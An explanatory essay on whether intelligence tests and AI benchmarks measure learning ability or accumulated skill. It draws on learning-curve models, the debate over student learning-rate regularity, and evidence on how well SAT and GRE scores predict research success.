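# Learning Ability or Accumulated Skill: What Intelligence Tests Should Measure in People and AI Systems

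## What a single test score can and cannot show

An intelligence test, a university entrance exam and an AI benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) each give a score for performance on one occasion. People usually want that score to help them predict later performance. A university wants to know which applicants will do well after three years of teaching. A company choosing an AI system wants to know how well it will handle work that no benchmark contains. Both outcomes depend partly on what the test-taker can already do and partly on how quickly they learn new things. The question is which of these a test should measure, and whether the answer is the same for people and AI systems.

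*Skill* here means how well a person or system performs a given task at a given time. *Skill-acquisition efficiency* is how much new skill a learner gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed defining intelligence as this efficiency. In people, skill and efficiency are correlated closely enough that tests taken in youth help forecast research careers. Chollet and others argue that an AI system can be highly skilled without acquiring skills efficiently, because training can supply almost any skill.

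### The learning curve

A learning curve is a plot of performance against experience. The simplest useful formula for one is

s(t) = A − (A − s₀)e^(−kt)

where s(t) is the score after an amount t of practice, s₀ is the starting level, k is the rate, and A is the ceiling, the score that the learner approaches with unlimited practice. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, treats this exponential form as the typical one when a learner repeats the same action under constant conditions.

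Each unit of practice closes the same fraction of the gap between a learner's current level and their ceiling, so the gains shrink as the learner improves. *Playing off the curve*, a study of chess ratings, illustrates this with a player who starts at 1,000 points, will end at 1,500, and gains about 20% of the remaining points each year. The player gains about 100 points in the first year, 80 in the second and 64 in the third.

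Real learning roughly follows this pattern, with exceptions. Psychologists long preferred a power law, in which each extra trial closes an ever smaller fraction of the gap, because it fitted their averaged data better. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains that averaging can itself produce that shape, because everyone contributes to a group's early improvement but only the slow learners contribute to its late improvement. Individual people's curves mostly fit an exponential. Evans and colleagues found that an exponential with a delay, in which progress is slow, then fast, then slow again, fitted better still in a clear majority of the tasks they analysed. The formula above has no term for such a delay, or for the plateaus that Bryan and Harter found among telegraph operators in the 1890s, but it keeps the three quantities of interest separate.

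Take two learners. Learner 1 starts at 60, has a ceiling of 80 and a rate of 0.1. Learner 2 starts at 40, has a ceiling of 95 and a rate of 0.3.

| Practice (t) | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 61.9 | 54.3 |
| 2 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 72.6 | 92.3 |
| No limit | 80 | 95 |

On the first day, learner 1 leads by 20 points. The curves cross shortly before t = 2, and by t = 10 learner 2 leads by almost 20 points. An examiner who picked the higher scorer on the first day would have chosen the better person for a job that begins the next day, but not for one that begins after long training.

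### What one score leaves open

A single score of 60 could belong to learner 1 with no practice or to learner 2 after about one and a half units of practice. Knowing the amount of practice helps, but it is not always enough to identify the learner. At the crossing point, both have practised equally and score about 63, yet one has nearly twice as far to go as the other. In algebraic terms, one score gives one equation with three unknowns (four if the examiner doesn't know t).

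Estimating how fast someone learned requires information from outside the test. If two pupils both started from zero, could both eventually reach 100, and both now score 60, their practice records are enough to tell them apart. Solving the formula for k gives a learning rate of about 0.09 for a pupil who needed 10 lessons and about 0.02 for one who needed 40, so the first learned four times as fast. But this inference requires knowing each pupil's starting point, ceiling and amount of experience, and an error in any of them makes the estimated rate wrong.

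A high starting score may hint at a slower rate of learning. In a balance-training experiment with six practice sessions, *Higher surface folding of the human premotor cortex* found that people who began well improved more slowly, as the researchers had expected from earlier work on motor learning. They adjusted each person's rate of improvement for starting performance before treating it as a measure of learning ability.

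Three tests at equal intervals can determine all three unknowns, but a small measurement error can greatly change the result. The ratio of the second gain to the first gives the rate, and the rate then gives the ceiling. With perfect measurement, the first three rows of the table would give learner 1's ceiling of 80 exactly. If the middle test read one point too high, 62.9 instead of 61.9, the same calculation would put the ceiling at about 64 and the rate at about fourteen times its true value.

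Large samples don't remove the difficulty. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million practice attempts by about 7,000 students, from primary school to college. The first analysis reproduced a published pattern in which students differed a great deal in where they started (a gap of about 20 percentage points of accuracy between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and very little in how fast they improved (about 1 percentage point per attempt). When the researchers refitted the same statistical model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in starting levels barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across the 20 datasets that allowed the comparison.

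Part of the reason is probably that the model fits a straight line (on a log-odds scale) to a curve that flattens, so the slope depends on which stretch of practice the line covers. Lee and colleagues list other possible causes, such as software that stops giving exercises to students who have mastered a skill, and they don't choose between them. Whatever the cause, a student's starting level is much easier to measure than their learning rate.

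Even an accurately measured learning rate depends partly on the task. In the simplest version of Novikov's model, a learner meets one of K equally common situations at each step and masters it at once. The resulting curve is very nearly exponential, with a rate of 1/K. Someone learning a job with 10 kinds of case would have a rate of 0.1, and the same person in a job with 100 kinds would have a rate of 0.01. Novikov also argues that a curve's shape mainly reflects how often different situations come up, and that nobody can infer from it how a learner works internally, because several quite different mechanisms produce the same shape. The model leaves out transfer and generalisation, as Novikov acknowledges, and those are a large part of what people mean by a quick learner. Even so, rates are comparable only between learners who practise the same thing under the same conditions.

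### Forecasting without explaining

A test can be useful simply because its scores forecast a later outcome. *Predictive validity* is the correlation between a test score and the later outcome it is meant to forecast. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe how an investigator gives the test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same people, and computes the correlation. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the score accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter. In their example, an employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks but may still use a block test because its scores forecast something the employer does care about.

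An employer can use a test score to predict performance without knowing why it predicts. If all the pupils in a class have the same learning rate and ceiling but start at different levels, practice narrows the gaps between them without changing their order. A test on the first day then predicts their final scores perfectly, even though no pupil learns faster than another. If the pupils instead start level and share a ceiling but learn at different rates, a test after a month also puts them in the order they will hold at the end of the year, this time entirely because some learn faster. Correlations alone are not enough to tell the two classes apart.

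Students with weaker preparation in mathematics do worse in introductory college chemistry courses. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course and found that initial knowledge varied strongly between students, while the rate of learning hardly depended on their mathematical preparation. If this is right, mathematical preparation predicts success in chemistry mostly through how much students know at the start rather than how quickly they learn. The finding about learning rates is less certain than the one about initial knowledge, given what Lee and colleagues found about how estimates of learning rates behave.

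A test score can be used to forecast an outcome without knowing why the two are correlated. Cronbach and Meehl say that the correlation coefficient, reported with the conditions and the sample, adequately describes predictive validity. The cause of the correlation matters when someone claims that the test measures a particular attribute, which Cronbach and Meehl call a question of construct validity. It also matters when someone applies the test to a new population, because the correlation came from one sample under one set of conditions and may not hold elsewhere. AI systems are a very new population, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which tests whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict usefulness in practice, describes that relationship as still relatively unmapped.

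### Where a language model can learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as sources of training data. Most of a model's knowledge enters its weights during pretraining. Pretraining has its own learning curve, in which error falls as a power law in the amount of data.

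The next step is *post-training*, in which the developer adjusts the weights again, using examples, feedback and practice tasks, to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Learning at this step can be narrow and very fast. *BeyondBench* (2025) demonstrates this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, whose score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 52.4% to 97.8% after it was deliberately trained on the benchmark's own questions. An examiner who saw only the second score would badly misjudge the model. In a fairer variant, the researchers trained the model on one set of generated problems and tested it on a fresh set, and its score still rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. Memorised answers could not explain that gain, so it presumably reflects real skill, but here too a later examiner might not know about the training that produced it.

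Then the developer stops training, and the weights no longer change. Benchmarks usually test the resulting *fixed-weight model*, or snapshot. Anthropic, for instance, saves snapshots throughout training and reports results from the final ones unless it states otherwise.

In use, a model works from its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own earlier output. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of 1 million tokens (word fragments) for Claude Fable 5.2, enough for several long books. A model may do better at a task after reading worked examples or the results of its own failed attempts. This improvement, which comes from information in the current input and doesn't change the model's weights, is called *in-context learning*. *From Context to Skills* (2026) uses the term more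 narrowly, for picking up simple task patterns from instructions and demonstrations, and treats learning new knowledge from a long, unfamiliar text as separate and harder. In either sense, the improvement is lost when the context is gone, unless what was learned is saved.

Finally, a successor replaces the model, often soon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026. The card for Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Learning between versions happens through more training, which the developer controls. A chart of rising scores across the three versions would resemble a learning curve, but each point would belong to a different set of weights, and what improved would include the developer's methods, data and computing power.

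Most benchmarks give a *static score*, a result on separate tasks where nothing learned on one task can help with the next. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, point out that designers deliberately make standard benchmark items diverse and independent, so a sufficiently capable model can do well without learning anything during the test. The examiner has one score and doesn't know how much past experience lies behind it. This is especially hard for outsiders to find out, because developers such as Anthropic keep the exact mix of training data private.

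A test can measure learning only if it gives the test-taker a chance to learn. *Continual learning* is lasting improvement across a sequence of tasks. It can work through stored notes, retained context or changed weights, so a system can improve while its model's weights stay fixed. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) pairs a frozen model with an external store that grows with experience. It scores the system while it learns and again afterwards, on new tasks with the store also frozen. The later scores were higher on three benchmarks and lower on two, so the result depends on when the system is tested, as it did for the two learners in the table.

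A system that answers questions about a long log of conversations has shown that it can find things in the log, but that isn't enough to count as learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such tests usually cannot establish whether a new capability formed during the evaluation, and calls for testing whether feedback improves later behaviour relative to suitable controls. As their control, Asawa and colleagues run the same system on the same tasks without its earlier experience, then subtract that score from the score with experience. The difference is the *learning gain*. A strong system that learned nothing would have a high score but a gain of about zero.

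## Ability to learn and acquired ability in theories of human intelligence

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they took intelligence to be and published their replies as *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn. Walter Dearborn gave nearly the same answer, and Herbert Woodrow called it the capacity to acquire capacity. Other contributors left learning out of their definitions. Thorndike defined intellect as the power to give good responses "from the point of view of truth or fact". Thurstone described an ability to hold back an instinctive reaction, rework it by trial and error in the imagination, and act on the result.

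Colvin saw that the tests of the day didn't match the definition. Vocabulary and arithmetic items require little ingenuity and mostly show what someone has already learned. They indicate learning ability only if everyone tested has had the same opportunity to learn, in which case whoever has learned less must be the weaker learner. Colvin thought children in the same school group came close enough to meeting this condition. Thorndike was more cautious and wrote that examiners should allow for unequal training and claim no more for a test than its demonstrated power to predict. He expected a 12-year-old's score to predict book-learning rather accurately, work with machines or crops less accurately, and dealings with people perhaps less accurately still.

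### Time, investment and repertoire

John Carroll, an American educational psychologist, put time into the definition. In *A Model of School Learning* (1963), Carroll defined a learner's aptitude for a task as the time that learner needs to master it under the best possible instruction. What someone actually learns then depends on a ratio:

degree of learning = f(time spent ÷ time needed)

If two pupils each spend 10 hours learning a task, the one who needs 10 hours masters it and the one who needs 20 falls short. The time spent depends on how much the school allows and how long the pupil persists. Poor teaching increases the time needed, especially for pupils who have trouble understanding instruction, which Carroll linked to general intelligence.

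Carroll's aptitude depends on more than learning rate. Learners need less time if they already know part of the material, as Carroll recognised, and the time also depends on the score the examiner counts as mastery. Changing that score can change which learner has more aptitude. In the earlier table, learner 1 has a high start and a slow rate, while learner 2 has a low start, a fast rate and a higher ceiling. To reach a score of 62, learner 1 needs about 1.1 units of practice and learner 2 needs 1.7. To reach 75, learner 1 needs about 14 units and learner 2 needs only 3.4, and learner 1 never reaches 85.

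Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two abilities. *Fluid ability* is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar material, for example to find the shape that completes a pattern. *Crystallized ability* is what a person has built up through schooling and culture, such as vocabulary. Cattell first proposed the distinction in the early 1940s and later added an investment theory, in which children apply their fluid ability to what they encounter at home, at school and through their interests, and so build crystallized ability. Two children with equal fluid ability can therefore end up with very different vocabularies. The distinction also fits how scores change with age, since performance on fluid tests declines from early adulthood while vocabulary holds steady or grows well into middle age.

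If Cattell was right that people use fluid ability to learn, a pattern test comes closer to measuring learning ability than a vocabulary test does. But it still measures how well someone reasons at that moment, not how much they learn, and researchers need follow-up data to find out whether people who do well on it go on to learn more than others. Existing knowledge also affects later learning, since a student who knows algebra will usually learn physics faster than one who doesn't.

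In the 1970s, Lloyd Humphreys developed an account of intelligence in which he saw no need to assume a hidden capacity behind test scores. He defined intelligence as a person's whole repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge at a given time, including learned ways of approaching new problems. Intelligence tests and school examinations both sample this repertoire, but they differ in how widely they sample and in how recently the test-taker learned the material. Humphreys accepted that biology affects how the repertoire grows, but in his account a test score reflects only the repertoire.

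Acquired ability can predict later performance even if nobody has a lasting advantage in learning. The psychologist John E. Anderson made an argument of this kind around 1940. Suppose that no child is a faster learner than any other, and that each gains a random amount of ability every year, unrelated to earlier gains and with the same variance each year. The total at age 16 includes the total at age 8, so the two correlate at √(8/16), or about 0.71, and ability at 8 accounts for half of the variation at 16.

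An ordinary IQ test, taken once, is compatible with all of these theories. The test-taker defines words, does mental arithmetic, completes patterns and repeats strings of digits, with little or no feedback. The examiner compares the total score with those of other people of the same age, but never teaches something and checks whether performance improves. Time affects the score only through this comparison by age. Early examiners divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. This quotient somewhat resembles an average speed since birth, but reading it as a speed of learning requires Colvin's assumption that the children had equal opportunities to learn.

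### Practice gains and dynamic tests

The obvious way to measure the ability to learn is to let people practise and see how much they improve. Woodrow reviewed such experiments in *The Ability to Learn* (1946). Improvement with practice correlated only weakly with intelligence scores, and people who improved a lot on one task did not reliably improve a lot on another. Woodrow had defined intelligence in 1921 as a capacity to acquire capacity, but he now concluded that the ability to learn was not the same as the intelligence that tests measure.

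Part of this result probably comes from how researchers measured improvement. A gain score is the second score minus the first, and the subtraction removes much of what is stable about a person while keeping the measurement error from both tests. If the two tests are equally reliable and their scores equally spread out,

reliability of the gain = (r − c) ÷ (1 − c)

where r is the reliability of each test and c is the correlation between them. Two very good tests with a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 give a gain with a reliability of only 0.5, so half of the variation in gains is noise. Suppose that true learning ability correlated at 0.5 with true intelligence. An investigator using these gains and an IQ test with a reliability of 0.9 would then expect to find a correlation of about 0.34.

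Gains also have biases that a larger sample will not remove. Someone who was unlucky on the first test will appear to improve, and someone who was lucky will appear to get worse, so error alone produces a negative correlation between gains and starting scores. People who start near the top of the scale have little room to improve, and going from 90 to 95 may take far more learning than going from 50 to 55. Since people with high IQs often start higher, these problems with the scale can hide a real connection between IQ and learning.

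In 1970 Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby advised researchers to frame questions about gains in other ways. David Rogosa and colleagues defended the gain score in 1982, pointing out that its reliability can be low simply because people improve by similar amounts, but they also recommended measuring people more than twice. *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* also recommends a full learning curve, because the slope between a test before teaching and one after is much less informative.

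*Dynamic testing* makes teaching part of the test. In one common design, the examiner tests a child, teaches something about the task, and tests again. In another, the examiner offers hints in a fixed order, from vague to explicit, and counts how many the child needs. The idea goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued in the 1930s that two children with the same unaided score may differ greatly in what they can do with help, and that this difference matters for their later development.

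There is some evidence that dynamic testing helps prediction. Lynn Fuchs and colleagues (2008) gave 122 third-grade pupils a dynamic test of algebra, along with ordinary tests of language, reasoning and mathematics, and then followed them through 16 weeks of teaching on word problems. The kind of teaching pupils received was enough to account for their results on problems close to the lessons. For problems further from the lessons, the dynamic test improved the forecast, even after accounting for language and earlier mathematical skill. Erin Caffrey and colleagues (2008) reviewed 24 studies and found that dynamic tests had a clearer advantage over traditional ones for pupils with disabilities than for typical pupils. An ordinary test may be least informative about children whose opportunities to learn have been unusual, which would fit Colvin's reasoning.

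When an examiner scores a dynamic test by subtracting the first result from the second, the difference has all the problems of other gain scores. Many researchers therefore use the score after teaching, or the number of hints the child needed. These measures are more reliable, but they again mix what the child knew beforehand with what the child has just learned.

### An apparent regularity in learning rates

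Educational software records hundreds of answers per student, so researchers can fit a curve where earlier investigators had two points. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) used such records to look for fast learners, hoping to find out what made them fast. They analysed 27 datasets from courses in mathematics, science and languages. Lee and colleagues later reanalysed the 1.3 million answers in these datasets, apart from one dataset that was no longer accessible.

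They divided each course into small skills, such as knowing to multiply first in 30 − 2 × 8, and counted how many opportunities each student had had to practise each skill. An answer counted as correct only if the student got it right at the first attempt without a hint. The software gave feedback on errors and help on request, so every question was also a chance to learn. They then fitted the model

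log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier opportunities

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering correctly. On this scale the step from 90% to 95% is larger than the step from 50% to 55%, which addresses one fault of simple gains. The starting level and the learning rate each combine an overall average with one adjustment for the student and another for the skill, so students don't look slow just because they practise a skill that everyone finds hard.

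The typical student began practice at about 65% correct, after a lecture or a reading, and gained about 2.5 percentage points per opportunity. Reaching 80%, which Koedinger and colleagues counted as mastery, took about seven opportunities. Students differed far more in their starting levels than in their rates:

| | Student at 25th percentile | Student at 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 55% | 75% |
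| Opportunities needed to reach 80%, given that start and an average rate | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Gain per opportunity | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Opportunities needed to reach 80%, given that rate and an average start | 7.9 | 6.9 |

By this measure, a slow learner needs one more practice question than a fast one, while a student who starts at a low level needs more than nine extra questions.

Koedinger and colleagues tested whether their method could detect differences in learning rate. It found that rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students, and when they simulated students with very different rates, it recovered those differences. Students' rates varied most in the language courses. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that these courses depend more on rote memory, whereas in mathematics students can often use reasoning to make up for a gap in their knowledge. They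 attribute the large differences in starting level to how much relevant practice students had before the course.

If they are right, a test of current skill should forecast results well in courses like these, because the main other difference between students that affects results is how much they practise. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger says that knowing where students start "can tell us a lot about where they will end up".

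The paper also makes the stronger claim that anyone can learn anything they want, given good conditions and enough practice, but the data support this much less well. The model has no separate ceiling for each student, so it predicts that anyone with a positive learning rate will eventually approach 100%, even if a real student would not. The students were also already enrolled in the courses and had generally met the entry requirements. Even the similarity of learning rates may depend on the software. According to KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners*, Koedinger expects students to learn at different speeds with pencil and paper, where some are better than others at checking their own work and seeking help.

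### Replication, objection and reanalysis

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, repeated the analysis with data from MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. They reproduced the published spread of learning rates almost exactly in five of the original datasets, then fitted the model to over 820,000 answers from more than 15,000 students across six MATHia topics. Starting levels again varied widely, while learning rates varied much less.

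The rates were more uniform in some topics than in others. For the area of composite figures, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was about 0.006 log-odds per opportunity, tiny next to the average rate of 0.16. For the parts of quadrilaterals, the gap was 0.118, about a quarter of the average rate. Simpson and colleagues read their results as robust support for the original finding, but warn that the model is very new. In several topics, its estimates of the average starting level were so imprecise that they suspected a problem with how it fitted their data.

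Replicating a result with the same model can't resolve an objection to how that model defines learning. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, points out that students answer their first practice question after the initial lesson. One student may start at 75% because they already knew the material, and another because they understood the lesson at once. The model assigns both a high starting level, so it misses any difference in learning ability that appeared during the lesson.

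Skycak illustrates this with the quartiles in the table above. Student A goes from 75% to 80% in three or four questions, a gain of 0.29 log-odds at about 0.08 per question. Student B goes from 55% to 80% in 13 questions, a gain of 1.19 at about 0.09 per question. They learn at about the same rate by the published definition, although B needs almost four times as much practice. The example clarifies the definition but is not evidence about real students, because Koedinger and colleagues calculated the 3.7 and 13.1 opportunities by assuming an average rate for both.

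The objection is still a good one. Koedinger and colleagues propose counting students' relevant practice before a course and checking whether it explains their different starting levels. Testing students immediately before and after the first lesson would address Skycak's point more directly. Skycak's evidence is anecdotal. One unusually gifted pupil scored 5, the top grade, on an Advanced Placement calculus exam after about 400 homework problems, while a class of five who each answered about 4,000 questions averaged 3.6. But that pupil had spent an hour a week talking about mathematics with Skycak for three years beforehand.

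Skycak also objects to calling the rates similar. The table's gains of 2.6 and 1.7 points do differ by a factor of about 1.5. Skycak puts the factor at 2 in log-odds, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's median figures. A gap of 0.018 between the quartiles, around a typical rate of 0.09, implies a factor of about 1.2. These are medians over many datasets and needn't agree exactly, but they don't obviously support a twofold difference.

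The sensitivity to practice length that Lee and colleagues found is a more basic problem. Some students made a handful of attempts at a skill, and others made more than 300. In one college dataset, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the observations, so a few very long sequences had most of the influence on the fit. Fast and slow learners also look much alike once their learning curves have flattened.

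The cap of ten attempts raised the estimated spread of learning rates by a median of 118% but the average rate by a median of only 18%, so it did not simply make all the students look faster. The spread tended to increase more in datasets where the cap removed more observations.

Lee and colleagues then left the sequences whole and fitted the model separately to those with up to ten attempts and those with more. Only nine datasets had enough data for this. In all nine, learning rates varied more among the short sequences, with a median increase in spread of 233%, while the spread of starting levels was about the same. In the short sequences of a high-school geometry dataset, for example, the average rate was 0.204 and the standard deviation 0.103, so a student one standard deviation above the average improved about three times as fast as a student one below it. In the long sequences, the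 average was 0.080 and the standard deviation 0.014, so the faster student improved only 1.4 times as fast.

Another reason to think the original figure is too low is that Koedinger and colleagues measured the spread of adjusted estimates. When a student has few answers, the model pulls that student's estimated rate towards the average, which narrows the spread. Lee and colleagues instead used the model's direct estimate of the variation between students and found a median standard deviation of 0.025 with all the data included. In a normal distribution, this would put the quartiles about 0.034 apart, compared with the 0.018 originally reported. A gap of 0.034 is still small in absolute terms, so this correction alone doesn't overturn the finding.

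The larger estimates aren't necessarily correct. Short sequences may overrepresent students who succeeded quickly or gave up, and chance can easily change the slope of a line fitted to a few answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that how much students differ in learning rate remains an open question. They expect the MATHia results to have the same weakness, because those results come from the same model and kind of data.

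Researchers therefore can't yet say whether students in ordinary courses differ slightly or several-fold in how fast they improve. Narrow laboratory tasks allow more control. In *Learning Efficiency* (2018), Christopher Zerr and colleagues had adults learn Lithuanian–English word pairs, which hardly any of them could have known already. Those who learned the pairs faster also remembered more of them later, which is decent evidence of stable differences in memorising word pairs. But Woodrow found only weak correlations between gains on different tasks, so the same people may not be quickest at algebra. Measuring a general learning rate would take several unrelated tasks, with new material, a test before the first lesson, and the same number of attempts for everyone.

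## Why tests taken in youth partly predict research success

Becoming an established researcher takes ten years or more, and it is hard to record anyone's learning curve for that long. Psychologists have instead compared people's early test scores with what they went on to do. The scores predict research success, but only modestly. One possible reason is that people who score well at 13 keep learning faster for the next twenty years, in which case a short test of present skill is also a rough test of learning ability. But they might also just keep a lead they already had, or use the same reasoning ability at 35 that they used in the test.

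### The SAT at 13 and the GRE before graduate school

One of the longest follow-ups is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Stanley's team gave gifted children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a university entrance exam that Americans normally take at about 17. The exam was hard enough at that younger age to spread out their scores, whereas nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum at 17.

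Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe more than 2,300 participants in the top 1% for ability. They divided the participants into quarters by SAT score and compared their careers more than 25 years later. In the general population, under 2% of people earn a doctorate and about 1% obtain a patent. Even the bottom quarter did well by that standard, but the top quarter did better, with 13.2% holding a patent compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter.

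The top quarter was nearly three times as likely as the bottom quarter to hold a patent, but most people in both groups had none. The correlation between being in the top rather than the bottom quarter and holding a patent is only about 0.15. A score can therefore be linked to a large difference in the odds of a rare achievement and still be a poor guide to any one person's career.

Lubinski and Benbow report on 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44% earned a doctorate, 24% published at least one peer-reviewed paper and 15% obtained a patent. These rates are far above normal, but about three quarters of the group had not published a peer-reviewed paper.

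Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 people who had scored at about this level before age 13 with 586 graduate students at top American programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally successful, for example in securing top tenure-track posts. So a childhood exam identified people about as promising as those admissions committees chose a decade later with much more information, although the exam selected only one child in 10,000.

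There is broader evidence from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which many American graduate schools have used to select students. The General Test covers verbal and quantitative reasoning, along with a third section that has changed over the years. The Subject Tests examine knowledge of a single field, such as chemistry or psychology. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations*, combined results from 1,753 samples and 82,659 students. They estimated these correlations for the whole pool of applicants:

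| Later outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Completing the degree | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Research output | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Citations | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

All the tests predicted grades much better than research output, measured by things like the number of papers a student published or presented at conferences. The quantitative test accounted for about 10% of the variation in grades and 1% of the variation in output, and a Subject Test accounted for about 17% and 4%. The research figures are the least certain in the table because they come from only about 3,000 people, mostly applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships in a 1966 study. Kuncel and colleagues could not rule out that in some settings the General Test does not predict output at all.

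Small correlations can still be useful to a very selective programme. Kuncel and colleagues imagine one that admits a tenth of its applicants and counts as successes the half of applicants who would perform best. If it chose at random, 50% of those admitted would be successes. Using a test that correlates at 0.10 with the outcome raises this to 57%, and using one that correlates at 0.41 raises it to 78%. By the same method, the Subject Tests' correlation of 0.21 with research output would give about 65%.

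### What selection does to a correlation

Researchers can follow only the students a programme admitted, and these students usually have similar scores. This *range restriction* makes a test look less predictive than it is among applicants.

Suppose that eight people apply, with test scores from 1 to 8, and that we could somehow observe how all of them would turn out as researchers, again ranked from 1 (worst) to 8 (best):

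| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later rank | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The test predicts research success very well, with a correlation of 0.90, and its only errors are to swap people in adjacent ranks. If the programme admits the four highest scorers, the correlation among its students is 0.60. If it admits only the top two, the higher scorer does worse and the correlation is −1. The programme was right to use the test, but anyone who studied only its students would conclude that the test was useless or even harmful.

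Real programmes are less extreme. In Kuncel and colleagues' data, the spread of quantitative scores among admitted students was about 73% of the spread among applicants. Correcting for range restriction and unreliable grades raised the correlation between verbal scores and grades from 0.23 to 0.34. Committees also make the test seem less predictive when they let one strength make up for another. If they admit people with poor scores only because of outstanding research experience, the low scorers in the programme will be unusually good in other ways.

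Some studies within doctoral programmes find that test scores predict almost nothing about students' success. In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) studied a programme at Vanderbilt University. After accounting for the other information in students' applications, they found that general GRE scores did not usefully predict who would finish the doctorate, publish more first-author papers or win an individual grant. With 683 students, though, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.075 in either direction. Kuncel and colleagues' uncorrected correlations between the General Test and research output were only 0.07 and 0.08, so the Vanderbilt result for papers is roughly what one might expect from their figures. The result for completing the degree is harder to reconcile, since their uncorrected correlation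 there was 0.14.

Another Vanderbilt programme made it possible to test whether range restriction was to blame, because it collected GRE scores but did not use them to choose students. The students' scores ran from the 1st to the 91st percentile. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) still found no association between scores and success. This is not strong evidence, because the group had only 28 students, according to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*. An observed correlation of zero among 28 people is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.37 and 0.37, a range that includes every figure for research output and citations in the table above.

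General tests seem to predict research output weakly among applicants and very weakly among students a programme has already selected. Tests predicted research success better in the precocious youth study, partly because its participants went on to a much wider range of careers. Only some of them became researchers, while everyone in a doctoral programme already has.

### From ability to knowledge to performance

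The best-known case for the learning explanation comes from research on ordinary jobs. In *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance* (1986), the psychologist John Hunter combined studies that measured general ability, job knowledge, and performance on a work sample in the same workers. In a work sample, an examiner watches someone carry out typical tasks. For civilian jobs, after corrections for measurement error and range restriction, ability correlated at 0.80 with job knowledge and 0.75 with performance, and knowledge correlated at 0.80 with performance.

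Hunter used path analysis to divide the 0.75 into two parts. If ability helped only by giving people more knowledge, it should correlate with performance at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The actual figure is higher, so ability seems to help in some other way as well. The size of that direct effect is

(0.75 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.80²) ≈ 0.31

The remaining 0.44 goes through knowledge. On this account, able workers do better mainly because they have learned more about the job, and partly because they reason better while doing it. This is close to Cattell's investment theory, in which people use fluid ability to build knowledge.

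As with Colvin's schoolchildren, inferring the workers' learning ability from their knowledge is safer if they have had similar experience. Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, added experience to the analysis, with data on 1,474 people. When they held experience constant, the path from ability to job knowledge became stronger, as one would expect if able people learn more from each year on the job. AI models may not have had similar experience, because their training can differ enormously in amount and content.

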